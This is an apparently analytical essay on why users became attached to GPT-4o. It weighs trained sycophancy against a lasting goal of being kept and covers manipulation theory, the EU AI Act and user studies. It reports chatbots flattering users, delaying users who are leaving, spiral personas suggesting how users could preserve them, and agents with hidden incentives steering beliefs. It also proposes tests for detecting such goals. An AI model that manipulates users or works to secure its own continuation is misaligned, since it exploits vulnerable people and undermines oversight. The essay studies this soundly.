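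The calculation assumes that each copy resembles the original. In the discussion below *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, one commenter questions this by comparing seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they already could. If seeds work like this, they carry little information and trigger something the model was already disposed to do. When the essay's author tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half produced a persona of the right kind. This result fits a disposition shared by several models, but we would also expect it if the seeds contained adequate instructions.

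Another commenter there attributes the copying to users' beliefs. People who think they have met a conscious being in distress have an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, much as believers do to distribute scripture. The author replies that the personas also encouraged users' sense of their own importance. These explanations are compatible, since a sycophantic model would tend to confirm both beliefs.

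A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* credits mainly GPT-4o's training and thinks the seeds and spores contribute little. Vague spiritual language delights some users, so training on approval would teach a model to produce it whenever a conversation headed that way. With slightly more difficulty, a model could learn to lead susceptible users towards such subjects. To learn to change users' personalities over months, it would need training that added up rewards from several conversations or used information about much later engagement. The commenter thought a version of GPT-4o that could do this reliably was still years away. Ash's training already uses rewards that extend days ahead, but those extending furthest were the hardest to learn from.

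The timing supports the commenter's emphasis on training. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, but *The Rise of Parasitic AI* found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o on 27 March, two weeks before it extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats. The vast majority of cases started with GPT-4o. The phenomenon declined noticeably from August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew the model, although some new cases still appeared. If the text alone had caused the cases, it should have spread more easily to models that were still available.

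All of this evidence is observational. The essay's author collected cases by hand, mainly from Reddit, and had few complete transcripts. The strongest predictors the author noticed were heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. There was no comparison group, so the list is only suggestive, but it indicates that users contributed a good deal to what happened. The rise in cases could also partly reflect the growing number of forums for posting them.

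Private chat logs help show whether the user or the chatbot started a behaviour. In one of the 19 sets of logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into many conversations, revising it between uses. The chatbot declared that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The request came from the user, though to someone without the logs this would look like a persona using a person to survive. Other cases may have begun differently, and finding out how often would take many more logs.

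*Persona Parasitology* offers a test that does not need private logs. If selection among texts is strong, distinct varieties should appear. Those that depend on a long private relationship should do less harm than those that spread through public posts, because the relationship can last only if the user can still function. According to the essay, if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Checking this would require a systematic count of cases over time, which neither essay provides.

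### Signs of a lasting goal

A habit and a lasting goal can produce the same warm reply, so a test to distinguish them has to use a situation where they would produce different replies.

| Situation | What a habit of warmth predicts | What a goal of being kept predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns that a user returns sooner after curt replies | It stays warm | It becomes curt with that user |
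| The model can save notes for later conversations | The notes concern the user's tasks and wishes | Some notes continue a plan that the user did not request |
| An attempt to keep the user fails | Similar replies follow | The model tries another tactic, perhaps days later |
| Nobody mentions replacing the model | The subject seldom comes up | The model raises it with unconnected users |
| The model learns that nothing can prevent its withdrawal | It stays as warm as before | Its warmth declines, unless it has another use |

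None of these signs is conclusive alone. A model can learn to treat some users differently as a habit, as the Llama model did when it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red things. Giving up approval today for a benefit next week is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the 45% example, warmth lowers approval at first, but training that counts approval over 20 conversations still produces it without any plan. A convincing test would use situations unlike anything in training and find that the model behaves differently in each but pursues the same aim.

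A model that does not turn curt may have no goal of being kept, or it may not have predicted that curtness would help. Testers would have to check that the model, when asked, could correctly predict the user's reaction.

The available findings are mostly consistent with habits and short-term aims. Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot more likely to say goodbye, and the companion apps' attempts to delay users who are leaving require at most an aim that lasts for one conversation.

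Two findings could be evidence of a lasting goal. A model trained on simulated users wrote about keeping someone coming back to therapy, and some spiral personas reportedly suggested how users could preserve them. But neither finding shows a model keeping the same aim while changing its tactics to suit the situation, and the reports about personas rarely include the whole conversation.

Researchers cannot yet answer this question from the largest collection of relevant logs, because of how its messages were categorised. Moore and colleagues sorted them into 28 categories and found that chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages, but no category covered a chatbot's attempts to secure its own continuation. Researchers could add one and check whether the chatbot or the user usually raised the subject first. If chatbots repeatedly raised it with users who had shown no interest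 in it, the steering explanation would be much more plausible.

### Memory and long-running agents

The claim that a chatbot has no lasting goal is harder to defend when the chatbot has saved memory than when every conversation starts from the weights alone. Suppose a model tries to persuade a user to buy a subscription, and saves a note to mention it again when the user is in a better mood. The next conversation begins with that note, and the model may act on it. The aim has then lasted beyond the first conversation without any change to the weights.

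The weak effect of memory in the British trial does not rule out a model using its own notes to pursue a plan, because the trial did not test for that. ChatGPT could draw on past chats, so showing that the later versions of GPT-4o had no lasting goal requires evidence beyond the design.

Agents weaken the claim further. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and often keeping its own notes. If a task takes three weeks, an aim held only for that task lasts as long as many aims that people would call lasting. Developers also have good reason to reward agents for results that take a long time to achieve, since an agent that cannot work towards them is of little use. That training could also reward influencing the user, if keeping the user pleased or dependent improved the result.

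Memory lets a plan persist between conversations, and rewards for later results can lead training to favour models that make plans. GPT-4o had memory, and OpenAI's release tests counted return visits, but no available evidence shows that the two combined to produce a plan for any user. A plan would be more likely in a system that is trained on return visits and writes its own notes. Training could favour whichever notes brought people back, perhaps beginning with harmless ones such as a reminder to ask about a job interview.

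Developers could look for such plans by deleting the notes and starting again with the same user. If the model stops pursuing the aim, the aim depended on the notes. If the aim keeps reappearing in new conversations and the model keeps finding new ways to pursue it, then the aim comes from the weights and the model has a lasting goal.

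## Does influence without a lasting goal count as AI influence?

A chatbot that carries no goal from one conversation to the next can still change how people feel and act. Whether this counts as AI influence depends on the standard used, and people arguing about GPT-4o often use different standards without saying so.

| Standard | What it requires | Who uses something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Users would have felt or acted differently if the chatbot had behaved differently | Social scientists who treat "manipulation" as a neutral word for influence |
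| Functional | The effect on users is a selected effect, so it helps explain why the behaviour was rewarded and kept | Researchers who define manipulation partly by its benefit to the system |
| Intentional | The model behaves as it does in order to have the effect | Philosophers who think that manipulators must mean to influence someone |
| Legal | The system's techniques distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, even if nobody intended this | The European Union, in its AI Act |

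The causal standard is the easiest to meet. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them. Warmth meets this standard because the British trial showed that it increased attachment. But a causal claim needs a baseline. People became more attached to a warm Llama than to a cold one, while Replika brought fewer people back than word games did. Both comparisons are fair, but they give quite different impressions of how much influence a friendly chatbot has.

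The functional standard excludes by-product effects. By this standard, training on ratings clearly produces a chatbot that influences users towards approval. Attachment is less certain, because it depends on how strongly release decisions based partly on return visits selected for it.

The intentional standard requires an aim, but not a lasting one. A model that tried to stop a user from logging off would meet it even if the aim ended with the conversation. A lasting goal is necessary only when the intended effect would occur in a later conversation, such as a return visit next week. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower definition of AI manipulation, in which the system covertly steers users towards an objective hidden from them. The definition sets no minimum time for which the system must hold that objective.

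### Does manipulation need intent?

Philosophers have argued mainly about manipulation, which is narrower than influence and usually implies a criticism. One of their test cases closely resembles OpenAI's release tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, describes an algorithm that tests variations on a digital platform and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as continued use. The platform could end up with features we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately. We might conclude that manipulation needs no intent, that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or that someone is at fault for being careless.

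*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Targeting suggests intent, and Carroll and colleagues quote a version of the definition that includes the word "intentionally". On this view, a warm chatbot without aims does not manipulate its users, though a company could use it to manipulate them. A common objection to the requirement that manipulation be covert is that many manipulative tactics are obvious. People usually notice nagging and guilt trips, and users of companion apps felt manipulated by clingy farewells because they could see what the chatbot was doing.

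According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get another person to do what one wants, while being reckless about the means, is enough for manipulation, even if the manipulator doesn't realise they have this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan did not consciously intend this. Both accounts weaken the requirement of intent, but they still depend on a person whose motives we can guess at.

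Michael Klenk sees manipulation as a kind of carelessness. A manipulator influences what someone does, thinks or feels without caring whether the method reveals any reason for that person to respond that way. Someone who praises a friend's business plan to cheer them up, without considering whether it would work, is careless in this sense even if the plan is sound.

Training on approval fits this description well, because a thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply but not whether they had a good reason to. Developers can supply some of the missing care by adding other training signals, such as those for correctness. On Klenk's view, the verdict therefore depends on how the developer trained and tested the chatbot as well as on how friendly it sounds. The April 2025 update of GPT-4o looks careless because OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and overruled the testers who had doubts.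 An equally warm model would look less careless if its developer had checked that it did not agree with false beliefs.

But only something capable of taking care can be careless, and Klenk's definition still refers to what the manipulator wishes. Both the wish and the lack of care are much easier to find in a company with targets for daily users than in a model's weights.

Pepp and co-authors include machines more directly, by dropping intent from the definition of manipulation. They develop this view in *Manipulative Machines* and explain it for a general audience in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, where they also discuss a counterexample. Someone accidentally makes a man called Daniel want to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This influences Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but the other person doesn't seem to have manipulated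 him. A definition without intent therefore needs another way to exclude such accidents.

The functional standard could do this. A platform's algorithm keeps features because they held users' attention, and approval-trained warmth is similar. Daniel's companion, by contrast, did not acquire its behaviour through past success with people like Daniel. Noggle classes Pepp and co-authors among those who think machines manipulate in a looser sense than people do. The training explanation needs only this looser sense, since its defenders are explaining an effect on users, not accusing the model of bad faith.

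### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes of manipulation on which behaviour can score high or low, rather than settling on one definition. Warmth trained by user approval scores very differently across the four.

Warmth trained by user approval scores highest on incentive, because training rewards warmth. Carroll and colleagues argued that models trained on human feedback probably have an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation. The incentive to make users attached is weaker unless training counts rewards from later conversations.

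On intent, warmth rates low or remains untested. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They discuss several ways to make this precise, including Ashton's definition, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A chatbot without memory can't observe that a user has returned unless the user mentions it, but it can observe that someone is still talking. By Ashton's definition, it could therefore intend to prolong a conversation but could hardly intend to bring anyone back.

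Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Users can see that a chatbot is warm, but they can't see that other people's ratings helped select the warmth, or that it may make the model more likely to agree with a mistake. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kind of ignorance matters. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully accepts it is being persuaded, not manipulated.

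Interviews suggest that users are partly aware of the risks. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Participants worried about dependency and one-sided validation but kept using the chatbots, often because they could not afford therapy or did not want to burden their friends. Most had first used the chatbot for practical tasks and gradually began confiding in it. One recalled not noticing this until a conversation proved upsetting: "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". The sample is far too small to show how common this is, but it illustrates how people can understand a risk in general and still not notice when it begins to affect them.

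Harm is the hardest to score. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition, which compares how people fare with how they would have fared without the system's action. By this measure, the British trial found no significant average effect of warmth on wellbeing after a month. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, warmth training increased factual errors, which could harm someone who asks about medicine. Harm to a typical user is therefore unproven, but serious harm to a few is plausible, though hard to attribute to warmth.

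A definition that required a high score on every axis would exclude approval-trained warmth for lack of intent. Carroll and colleagues explain why one might hesitate to drop the intent requirement. Without it, a system would count as manipulative even if it tried a harmful, covert and rewarded behaviour only once, while exploring during training. This is a good reason to exclude one-off behaviour, but not warmth, which is a stable habit that recurs across users.

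### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation of the ban in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the law differently.

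Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
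4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must be met, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly, partly because the penalties are so severe.

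The words "objective, or the effect" mean that the third condition can be met in two ways. The objective can belong to the company that provides the system, the organisation that uses it, or the system itself, including an implicit objective that nobody programmed. Without such an objective, the effect is enough. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into excessive exercise, which could cause a heart attack, even though the provider may have wanted only to promote healthy habits.

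Under European law, the effect is enough to meet the third condition, but the second still requires a certain kind of technique, which for manipulation must be "purposefully" manipulative. The Commission interprets this word broadly, citing Carroll and colleagues. A system can qualify even if no human intended the manipulation, for example because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because such techniques earned reward in training on human feedback. But "merely incidental" manipulation does not qualify if the company took suitable precautions wherever significant harm was reasonably likely.

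Attachment as a by-product tests this distinction. The company's lawyers could say that the company trained the chatbot to give pleasant replies and that any attachment was incidental. A regulator could answer that a trained habit affecting millions of conversations is not a random lapse. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the axes of incentive, intent and covertness to the Act, supports the regulator. It contrasts incidental manipulation, such as random chance, with a systematic pattern that produces an outcome, and adds that a system can have intent without reasoning as a person does. The regulator's case would also be stronger once the company knew that some users were coming to harm.

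Ordinary warmth would probably not meet the ban's other thresholds. In the Commission's examples, the ban could cover a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and encourages addiction-like use, potentially leading to harms such as suicidal behaviour. It would not cover a companion whose human-like manner makes users more engaged, if serious harm, unhealthy attachment and dependency are not reasonably likely. The modest extra sadness that warmth caused in the British trial seems much closer to the second example, while some allegations in the American lawsuits over GPT-4o resemble the first.

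Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches, which favours a chatbot that harms very few people. They can consider particular individuals instead when that approach works badly, as with highly personalised manipulation. Article 5(1)(b) separately protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says loneliness is not such a situation, though exploiting it could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

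The European Commission's *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, widens the ban to include harms that build up over time, which fits attachment, and techniques that people notice but cannot resist. It narrows the ban by not treating lawful commercial practices such as advertising as manipulative in themselves, and by allowing for outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee.

### A slot machine, a dog and a salesperson

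More familiar cases help show what each standard covers. Suppose a manufacturer tests several slot machines and keeps the one people play longest, breeders choose the most affectionate dogs for many generations, and a shop pays its staff a commission.

| Case | Causal | Functional | Intentional | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | Yes | Yes | Only on the manufacturer's part | No, unless it uses AI and meets the other conditions |
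| Affectionate dog | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, on the dog's part | No |
| Salesperson on commission | Yes | Often, because the shop keeps people who sell | Usually | No |
| Approval-trained chatbot | Yes, for attachment | Yes for approval, perhaps for attachment | Little evidence on the model's part | Only with a prohibited technique and likely significant harm |

The slot machine is the clearest case of something that influences people without having a goal. Everyone agrees that it affects players even though it doesn't want money. We blame the manufacturer, who knew what its tests of the machine were measuring.

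Dogs show that a trait can be selected for its effect on people's feelings without being sinister. Owners know that dogs seek affection, generally welcome it, and often benefit. A dog may also remember which owner gives in to begging, so it may have more of a lasting goal than a chatbot without memory. But a chatbot, unlike a dog, also gives advice, and it does so in the same friendly voice it uses for companionship. Its warmth can therefore influence decisions to which warmth is irrelevant, for example by making a foolish investment sound wise.

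The salesperson usually does intend to sell, so a closer comparison with a chatbot is a shop that pays no commission but each year keeps the assistants whose customers return most often. After a few years the staff will be unusually charming, although no assistant has ever been charming in order to keep the job. It would be unfair to call any of them manipulative. But the customers are responding to charm that the shop selected because it brings them back, and the shop is responsible for that influence even if its staff are sincere.

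### The model, the developer and the raters

People would ordinarily say that the model influences users, because users read its replies. That is accurate as a causal description, like saying that a slot machine kept someone up all night, but it does not make the model responsible. Carroll and colleagues say that even when they speak of a system's intent, they are "emphatically *not* absolving designers", who must still make sure that the system is safe.

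The users who rated replies also contributed, though each had almost no effect. In the earlier bicycle tyre example, training on everyone's ratings raised the warm reply's share from 50% to about 98%. With a million ratings, changing one would have moved the final share by less than one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The raters were influential only as a group, but they didn't act together. Each said which of two replies was better, without deciding how strongly training should favour such replies or who would receive them.

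Other people's tastes therefore influence even the users who would have preferred the plain reply, since they now rarely receive it.

The developer decided how strongly to favour warm replies, which approval signals to use and which version to release. Baron's account fits the developer better than it fits the model or the raters. A company that wants more daily users and gives little thought to why they return has both the aim and the recklessness, even if no employee wanted anyone to become dependent. Vecchione and colleagues similarly conclude from their interviews that accountability should cover the design of these systems and the incentives behind it, not only individual replies or the handling of crises.

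How much the company is to blame for this depends on what it could foresee. In early 2024, a developer could more easily have been surprised that users would grieve over a friendly default model, but the protests and lawsuits over GPT-4o have since made that risk clear to every developer.

### Pleasant products and particular causes

An obvious objection to calling any of this influence is that, by a purely causal standard, every pleasant product influences its customers. People return to a bakery because they like the bread, and they would go elsewhere if it were worse. If that counts as influence, the term no longer distinguishes the cases worth worrying about.

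This objection is correct as a criticism of the causal standard. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, which would be useless if it did not change what students believe. The functional standard does not fully answer the objection either, because a baker keeps a popular recipe for the same reason that OpenAI keeps a popular model. Both standards establish that an effect exists and help to explain it, but they do not determine whether it is objectionable.

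Klenk's concern with reasons distinguishes the cases better. The taste of bread is a good reason to buy it, and the pleasure of a friendly conversation is a good reason to have another one. To that extent, a warm chatbot is like the bakery. But that pleasure is not a reason to believe what the chatbot says about a medicine. In the British trial, warmth slightly increased people's reliance on the model without making it seem significantly more helpful. Some of that increase may reflect a reasonable wish for sympathy, but it is the kind of effect that would concern Klenk.

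Influencing users to return and approve also differs from influencing them towards a particular cause. Approval-based training rewards a chatbot for pleasing whoever is talking to it, so which way it moves opinions depends mostly on the user. Suppose 100 users lean left, 100 lean right, and the chatbot's agreement moves each of them five points further in their own direction. The gap between the two groups grows by ten points, but the average opinion doesn't change. A chatbot that favoured one side would move the average. Researchers testing for an AI with an agenda should therefore look for a shift shared by users who began with different views, while those studying the effects of sycophancy should look for a wider spread of opinion.

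The campaign to keep GPT-4o blurs this distinction, because returning to the product had itself become a political cause. Users with no other politics in common all wanted the same model back, as you would expect if each had become attached to it separately. The training explanation doesn't require that GPT-4o was rewarded for inspiring petitions, and the campaign opposed what OpenAI wanted at the time. The campaign could be an effect of attachment that nobody selected for, at least until OpenAI began considering the protesters' preferences in later models.

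Someone else could also give the chatbot a cause to promote once users are attached to it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs, at least briefly, during everyday requests for advice. Whether attached users are easier to influence this way is a separate empirical question, but an advertiser would want to know. The European Commission's examples of an objective to distort behaviour already include a chatbot that exploits emotional dependency in advertisements. In that case the company's aim is enough to count as the objective, even if the chatbot's warmth began as an innocent by-product of training.

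## Are preferences that the product helped to form still ordinary consumer preferences?

Under the consumer-preference explanation, GPT-4o did not steer anyone, and users' preference for it is their own and deserves the weight that companies and regulators usually give to what customers want. Defenders of the training explanation accept the first claim, because in their view the model had no lasting goal. They question the second, because GPT-4o helped to form the preference of the people who want it back.

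We usually give consumer preferences weight for two reasons. When customers keep choosing a product, we normally take this as evidence that it is good for them. We also think they are entitled to choose it, within limits, even if we doubt that it is good for them. For example, we think adults are entitled to smoke a pipe, even though choosing to do so for forty years doesn't show that it is healthy. A preference could therefore lose much of its value as evidence and still deserve most of the respect we usually give it.

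### Galbraith and Hayek

Economists were arguing about wants that producers create long before chatbots existed. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the idea that a rich country should keep producing more goods because people want them. He argued that in a rich society production itself creates many wants, whereas hungry people don't need to be told they want food. People want what they see their neighbours have bought, and producers create further desires through advertising. He called this the dependence effect.

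Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons appear on their own, it makes sense to help him find the goods. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying them only stirs them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith objected to defending production by pointing to wants that production had created, even though he had no objection to strange or frivolous wants. He concluded that goods nobody would want without such persuasion are not urgent at all.

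The economist Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in 1961 with *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He agreed that few wants are innate, probably only those for food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest from others, but he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted literature before someone produced it, so by Galbraith's reasoning literature would be worthless, and a teacher who gave pupils a taste for poetry would have done nothing useful.

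Hayek also distinguished influencing wants from determining them. Every producer tries to make people like its products, but so do its rivals, and customers learn from one another, so no single producer decides the outcome. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he thought no producer could.

The Austen example answers the simplest objection to GPT-4o's devoted users, that they would never have wanted the model if they hadn't used it. The same is true of anyone's favourite novelist and of most friends. Galbraith's demon example also supports their case a little. A lonely person's wish for company usually exists before they use any chatbot, so a developer that meets it is not only satisfying a want it created. The wish for GPT-4o in particular, rather than another chatbot or a person, is closer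 to the cultivated kind. Given Hayek's concession, how much that matters depends on how close a developer can come to determining what its users want.

### What a chatbot adds

OpenAI clearly could not control what its users wanted. In August 2025 it wanted them to prefer GPT-5, but a vocal group still preferred GPT-4o. However, a company can have more influence than an ordinary advertiser without having complete control, and a chatbot can do several things that a silk shirt can't.

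A chatbot can use what someone told it a minute ago about their divorce, whereas an advertiser traditionally sent one message to millions of people. Good doctors and hairdressers also respond to the individual, and doing so is much of what makes a chatbot useful, so it isn't suspect in itself. But it also lets a model treat people differently according to what each will reward, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did, and each user sees only how the model treats them.

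A chatbot also simulates care, whereas a novel can move readers who don't think it cares about them. Some users seem to have wanted GPT-4o partly because they believed it cared about them, and nobody has shown that it did. If that belief is false, their preference is based on a mistake about the product, like a collector's fondness for a fake antique he thinks is real. Other users know they are talking to a program and value the comfort anyway, so their preference doesn't depend on that mistake.

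Hayek thought that even if only one producer tried to influence a customer, other people's example would soon have a stronger influence. That safeguard may be weaker when the product is a private conversation, and weaker still if using it reduces contact with other people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Those who stopped for two weeks met other people in person more often and felt less lonely than those who stopped for a day. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. The effects were small, at 0.18 standard deviations for meeting people and 0.10 for loneliness, but they suggest that chatbots slightly reduce the contact with other people that Hayek's argument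 relies on.

The most important difference is that OpenAI adjusted GPT-4o to win users' approval, which the model's defenders also cite as evidence of its value. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all candidate models are good for users in the long run and the other half merely please them. Without training on approval, users like 80% of the good models and 40% of the merely pleasing ones. Learning that users like a particular model then raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 67%, which is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4). If training on approval raises those figures to 90% and 75%, learning that users like a model raises the chance only to 55%, or 0.9/(0.9 + 0.75). Users are happier with both kinds of model, but their approval is a weaker guide to which kind they have. Approval is still some evidence that a model is good, so Galbraith goes too far in giving it no weight.

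### The sceptic's best case

Users may have wanted GPT-4o back because it was better for them. In a forum debate about the model, one commenter objected to treating every demand for its return as a symptom of "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. Users would make the same demands if GPT-4o was better attuned to people's emotions than GPT-5, helped most of those who relied on it and harmed a small minority. Most of the protesters would then be losing something valuable because it harmed a few others, and their anger would be reasonable.

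The commenter also gave a neutral account of how GPT-4o came to help with the protest. People who were upset about losing the model naturally asked it how to keep it. It offered suggestions and wording, and its style showed in their posts. Saying that GPT-4o orchestrated the campaign makes these people sound like helpless pawns. The neutral account is at least as plausible, and it is consistent with both the training explanation and the sceptic's view, since neither requires the model to have had a plan.

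Defenders cite a study of people who used the companion app Replika as evidence of real benefits. Participants valued its constant availability and lack of judgment. According to a comment on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a LessWrong post, 3% of them said, without being asked, that the chatbot had prevented them from attempting suicide. Such reports deserve to be taken seriously, but without a comparison group we can't tell what would have happened otherwise. The data date from late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and according to another comment, any preference training Replika's models had received by then was quite different from the later kind. The study therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o has the same benefits, though it suggests that a chatbot can comfort people without having been trained on the reactions of millions of ChatGPT users.

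The replacement may also have been worse for some people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested this complaint by running GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, and having an automated judge score the replies. All three models averaged between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy, with no significant difference. The newest, GPT-5-mini, was better at recognising a crisis. GPT-4o scored only 3.6 on this measure when a minor began to disclose self-harm, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was somewhat worse at avoiding advice best left to professionals, especially with users who had panic attacks.

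These results weaken the claim that OpenAI simply replaced a caring model with a cold one, but they don't show that users imagined the change. The researchers instructed all three models to be warm, which would hide a difference in how warm they were by default. The scripted users sent the same messages whatever the model replied, so no rapport could develop. And GPT-5-mini was one of the smaller models of its generation, so it is an imperfect stand-in for what GPT-4o's paying customers received.

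### Grief in public posts

How attached the protesters seem depends heavily on which posts researchers read. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, immediately after the first withdrawal. More than 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito and a language model independently assigned each post to one of six categories, and Naito made the final decision on the 27 posts where they disagreed. Emotional attachment accounted for 78% of the 74 Japanese posts but only 38% of the 76 English ones. Only six of the 150 posts were categorized as comparisons of the models' performance.

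Naito attributes the gap to culture. On this view, Japanese users tend to think of themselves through their relationships and so described losing a partner, while English speakers more often protested, used irony or joked. If this is right, it supports Hayek, because OpenAI's training was only one influence on what these people wanted. But the method may have widened the gap, because Naito assigned ambiguous posts to the more emotional category, and an ambiguous emotional tone was more common in Japanese. ChatGPT may also have sounded different in the two languages. And a public post shows how someone chose to express a loss in the first 48 hours, which may be a poor measure of how strongly or how long they felt it.

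De Freitas and colleagues' study of Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT covers a longer period and far more posts. According to *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard University article (Boles, 2026), the researchers classified 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each company's update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika removed erotic roleplay, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI introduced GPT-5. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

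These are counts of words in posts, not clinical assessments. Reddit users choose to post, and are more likely than most people to be heavy users. An unpopular update may also prompt people to post for the first time, so the rise in negative posts doesn't necessarily mean that the same people became unhappier. De Freitas suspects that users' circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline, and the apps' design both contributed.

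De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se", because it can give people a sense of security and support. He thinks the risk is that a company's decisions can then hurt them. This seems a fairer reading of the posts than treating them as delusion or as proof of a good product. People can grieve for a relationship whether or not it was good for them, so we can't tell from their grief whether this one was.

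Some of the protest doesn't depend on attachment. Of the posts Wu collected, 2,284 gave users' rights as their only reason for keeping GPT-4o, about a tenth of those that gave any reason. Someone can object to losing a choice they had paid for, whatever made them like the product.

### Time away, full information and a blind comparison

A preference deserves more weight if it persists after we remove things that could have distorted it. We could ask whether attached users still want the model after a break, after they learn how the company trained it, and when they don't know which model they are talking to.

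The trial by Zhao and colleagues is the best available evidence on time away from AI. People who had given up AI for two weeks said they used it less than the comparison group over the next two weeks, but usage data from the 326 participants who agreed to share it showed no significant difference. Most people therefore seem to have returned to ChatGPT much as before, although they had felt less lonely without it and still felt less lonely two weeks later. They still wanted to use ChatGPT after the break, but they may not have known beforehand that they would feel less lonely without it.

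This doesn't tell us much about people who were attached to GPT-4o. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who regarded a chatbot as their closest friend would probably have refused.

The withdrawals of GPT-4o were a rougher test. Posts in Wu's collection peaked in February 2026, six months after the first protest, so a core of users had a lasting objection. But paying customers had been able to use GPT-4o for most of those six months, so many of the protesters had not really been without it. After the second withdrawal the posts gradually declined, which could mean that people missed the model less or that they had given up hope of getting it back. A more informative test would be to offer attached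 users the model again a year later and see how many accept. Even then, a refusal would not prove that the original preference was mistaken, since people also stop missing friends who have moved abroad, even though those friendships were worth having.

No researchers seem to have published an experiment in which they told attached users how a company trained their chatbot and then asked whether they still wanted it. The nearest evidence is from Sharma and colleagues, who found that users' ratings of Claude were low where users showed regret and high where they had adopted false beliefs. Some users had acted on such beliefs, for example by moving house or ending a relationship, and most of these users still held the beliefs. People may never get the information that would make them withdraw their approval.

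Many of GPT-4o's defenders have already passed a weak version of this test. They still wanted the model after OpenAI publicly described one of its updates as sycophantic in April 2025, and while the press repeated the charge throughout the protest. But users can easily assume that a general warning about flattery applies to other people. A stronger test would show them that the model had praised their plan and somebody else's opposite plan in much the same words. Researchers could randomly choose half of a group of attached users to see such pairs, give the others neutral information about chatbots, and then let everyone choose a model for the following month. Some people might well keep their old choice, just as filmgoers can enjoy a happy ending while knowing that the studio picked it because test audiences liked it.

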